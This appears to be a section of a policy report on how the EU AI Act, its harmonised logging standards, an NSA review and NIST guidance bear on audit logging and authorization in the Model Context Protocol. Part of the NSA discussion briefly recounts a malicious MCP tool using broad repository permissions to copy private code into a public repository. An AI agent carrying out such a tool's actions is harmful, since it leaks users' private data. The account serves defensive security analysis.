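The Act may have more effect through the manufacturers. They must check the open-source components they use, report any flaws they find to the maintainers, and share the fix if they have written one. This should bring more engineering time to MCP's libraries, where most developers would benefit from it. But manufacturers will mainly contribute fixes, and they can keep a new logging feature in their own products.

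### Logging and marking under the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

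Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Companies that use the systems have a similar duty. Six months would have been long enough for the false police tip, but perhaps not for the January security incident that Anthropic's staff found in August.

Most MCP hosts and servers fall outside these rules, because an assistant that clears out old drafts, for example, isn't normally high-risk. The same assistant could be covered if a company used it to screen job applicants.

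The marking duty is broader. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. The Act doesn't name a format, and C2PA records are one option. The duty applies to these providers and doesn't stop a social network from deleting the mark. There is also a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to the law firm Cobalt.

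In July 2026 the EU changed several dates through European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in high-risk uses such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging in AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking by systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
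| Marking by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

Lawmakers cited late technical standards as a main reason for delaying the high-risk rules. Standards bodies can therefore delay a legal duty by working slowly, even though they cannot change it.

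### From law to harmonised standard

The AI Act says that high-risk systems must keep logs but leaves most of the details to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the Commission requests to support a particular law. European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the route, which runs as follows:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more of the three recognized European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
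2. For the AI Act, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes the draft. Experts join it through their national standards bodies.
3. The draft goes out for a public enquiry, in which national members comment and vote.
4. The standards bodies publish the final text, and the Commission checks it against the law.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

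A company that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to show compliance some other way.

Step 3 used to lead to a separate formal vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip that vote for delayed AI standards if the enquiry result was positive. They will address the enquiry comments in the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). This saves time, but a critic who finds a weak logging rule may have to wait until the second edition for a response, whereas an IETF working group would have to answer the objection before publishing.

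#### Progress on AI logging

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to be both adopted and cited. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its citation on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The logging standard is further behind and has two layers. The international bodies ISO and IEC are writing ISO/IEC 24970, which covers general methods for recording events in AI systems. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one the enquiry stage.

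The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, storing and protecting the logs, and respecting privacy. It also requires companies to keep reassessing which events they log. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists publication for 30 May 2027. If the Commission then took as long as it did with EN 18286, the citation would come around the start of September, three months before the first logging duties apply. That would leave companies little time to change their software, and even less if the standard were delayed again.

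#### Why MCP can't supply the presumption

A company that followed MCP wouldn't get the presumption of conformity even if the protocol's maintainers made detailed audit logs mandatory. The Agentic AI Foundation isn't one of the three recognized bodies, and the Commission hasn't asked it for a standard. Only a citation in the Official Journal creates the presumption, and the Commission's own codes of practice don't create it either.

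The scope would also be wrong, because MCP covers messages between a host and its servers, while Article 12 covers the whole AI system, including decisions that never involve a tool call. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a full record of inputs, outputs and tool calls still isn't enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, which ordinary system logs don't capture. Regulators haven't settled whether this interpretation of the law is correct, but it is a good reason not to treat a protocol log as proof of compliance.

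Foundations can contribute to European standards indirectly. ISO and IEC can adopt specifications from approved outside bodies. The Linux Foundation's standards arm used this route for SPDX, its format for listing software components, which became an international standard in 2021. An MCP audit format could follow the same route, and a European standard could then refer to it. MCP's maintainers would have to write the format first, and the process would take years.

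### The NSA's review of MCP

The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published on 20 May 2026, is the most detailed government criticism of MCP. It concludes that the protocol's spread has "outpaced the development of its security model".

Unlike several researchers, the agency correctly read MCP's first authorization rule as making authorization optional. It points out that many products have no authentication. Products that do have it often fail to separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. For example, users of GitHub's MCP server gave its tools blanket access to their code repositories, which allowed a malicious tool to copy private material into a public repository. A narrower authorization scope would have limited the damage.

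The NSA found that MCP gives only basic guidance on logging and leaves developers to decide what to record. Many record nothing or only minimal operating data.

Its main recommendations are to:

- log every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved, and if possible a fingerprint of the result
- sign messages and give them an expiry time, so that attackers can't alter or resend them
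- run tools in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible
- use a local server for private data
- scan company networks for MCP servers that need no login or that nobody approved

The paper doesn't weigh the privacy cost of the first recommendation, although exact parameters often contain personal data.

The NSA assessed the November 2025 version of MCP. The July 2026 release dealt with some of its complaints.

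| NSA's finding | July 2026 version of MCP |
|---|---|
| Access control is optional | Unchanged |
| An attacker who steals a session number can impersonate a client | Mostly answered, because each request now stands alone, but a stolen bearer token still works |
| Servers can make requests of clients, which opens new routes for attack | Partly answered, with a limit on when servers may prompt users and the deprecation of sampling |
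| Developers decide what to log | Partly answered, with standard names for trace identifiers, but the audit log is still only recommended |
| Messages have no signatures or expiry times | Not answered |
| A trusted server can change its tools without new approval | Not answered, and tool definitions still have no field for a signature |

The NSA's paper probably didn't prompt these changes. It came out ten weeks before the release, and the maintainers had already settled the contents by then if they closed their review window as early as they plan to for the next release.

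The paper isn't binding. In its press release, the NSA calls it guidance and advises adopters to proceed with caution (NSA, 2026). But the NSA also sets requirements that suppliers must meet to win contracts for national security systems. Demand from government buyers doesn't always favor the safer option, as the dispute over standalone ML-KEM showed.

### NIST and government purchasing

In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked the public about AI agent security, and in February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. That month its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization, which discussed logging and named MCP and OAuth among the relevant standards. All three were plans for future work or requests for ideas, and private companies don't have to follow NIST's guidance.

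Federal agencies have to apply NIST's general security controls, which were written long before MCP. The catalog includes controls for all three features, but not all of them are required for every system. NIST's standard selections require every federal system to keep audit records that show who did what, when and with what result. They require least privilege, the principle behind narrow authorization scopes, only for systems of moderate or high impact. The provenance control isn't in any of the standard selections, so it applies only if an agency adds it.

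An agency that connects an agent to its files through MCP therefore needs logs whether or not the protocol requires them. Its suppliers can produce those logs with a gateway, and the rules give them no particular reason to change MCP.

Federal purchasing rules for software provenance have already become weaker. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect a signed form from their software suppliers. Suppliers had to confirm, among other things, that they kept provenance records for their own code and for outside components, as far as feasible. In January 2026 the office withdrew the requirement as too burdensome and let each agency decide whether to use the form. Governments, like foundations, can drop a safety requirement because it is a burden to meet, although here the office was also responding to doubts about whether the paperwork improved security.

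### Small companies and the cost of compliance

Critics argue that these laws favor large companies. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. For example, a hypothetical audit system that costs €200,000 to build and document would cost 10% of annual revenue for a company that takes in €2 million a year, but 0.01% for one that takes in €2 billion.

Large companies can also influence the standards more easily, because shaping the European logging standard means attending meetings for years. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive this process is. The Commission points to a fellowship programme that has given more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts. That averages less than €8,000 each, enough to pay for only a short period of a specialist's time.

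The 2026 amendments try to reduce the burden with simplified documentation, lighter quality-management rules and lower maximum fines for smaller companies. The AI Act also doesn't require developers who publish free, open-source tools to sign an agreement with the makers of high-risk systems that use them. This exemption protects hobbyists, but it may push customers towards large vendors. A bank that needs evidence about a tool, for example, will prefer a supplier that can promise in a contract to provide it.

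The cost objection is a good argument for building these features into MCP's official libraries. A small company could then get a tested audit log for free, and its larger competitors would lose some of the advantage their compliance teams give them. If the libraries don't include one, each small company will have to build a log or buy one from a gateway vendor.

### Regional differences

Different laws could also split one protocol into several, and the damage can last long after the laws change, as it did with encryption. The IETF rejected "export grade" encryption in 1995, but it survived in software for years after the US relaxed its export rules. In 2015, researchers showed that an attack called FREAK could force some browsers and servers to fall back on it.

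Logging is less likely to cause this kind of split, because two programs can exchange messages even if they keep different records. A company can often keep the records its strictest market requires and sell the same product everywhere. The European standard also builds on an international one, so companies elsewhere can use the same basic methods.

Conflict is more likely over what the logs contain. The NSA wants them to include exact parameters, while EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A log designed for a US defense contractor could therefore be unlawful for an employer in Germany. MCP's maintainers could handle this with a small common record and optional fields for each region's rules. They would have to agree on the common record before suppliers' own formats became too widespread to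 replace.
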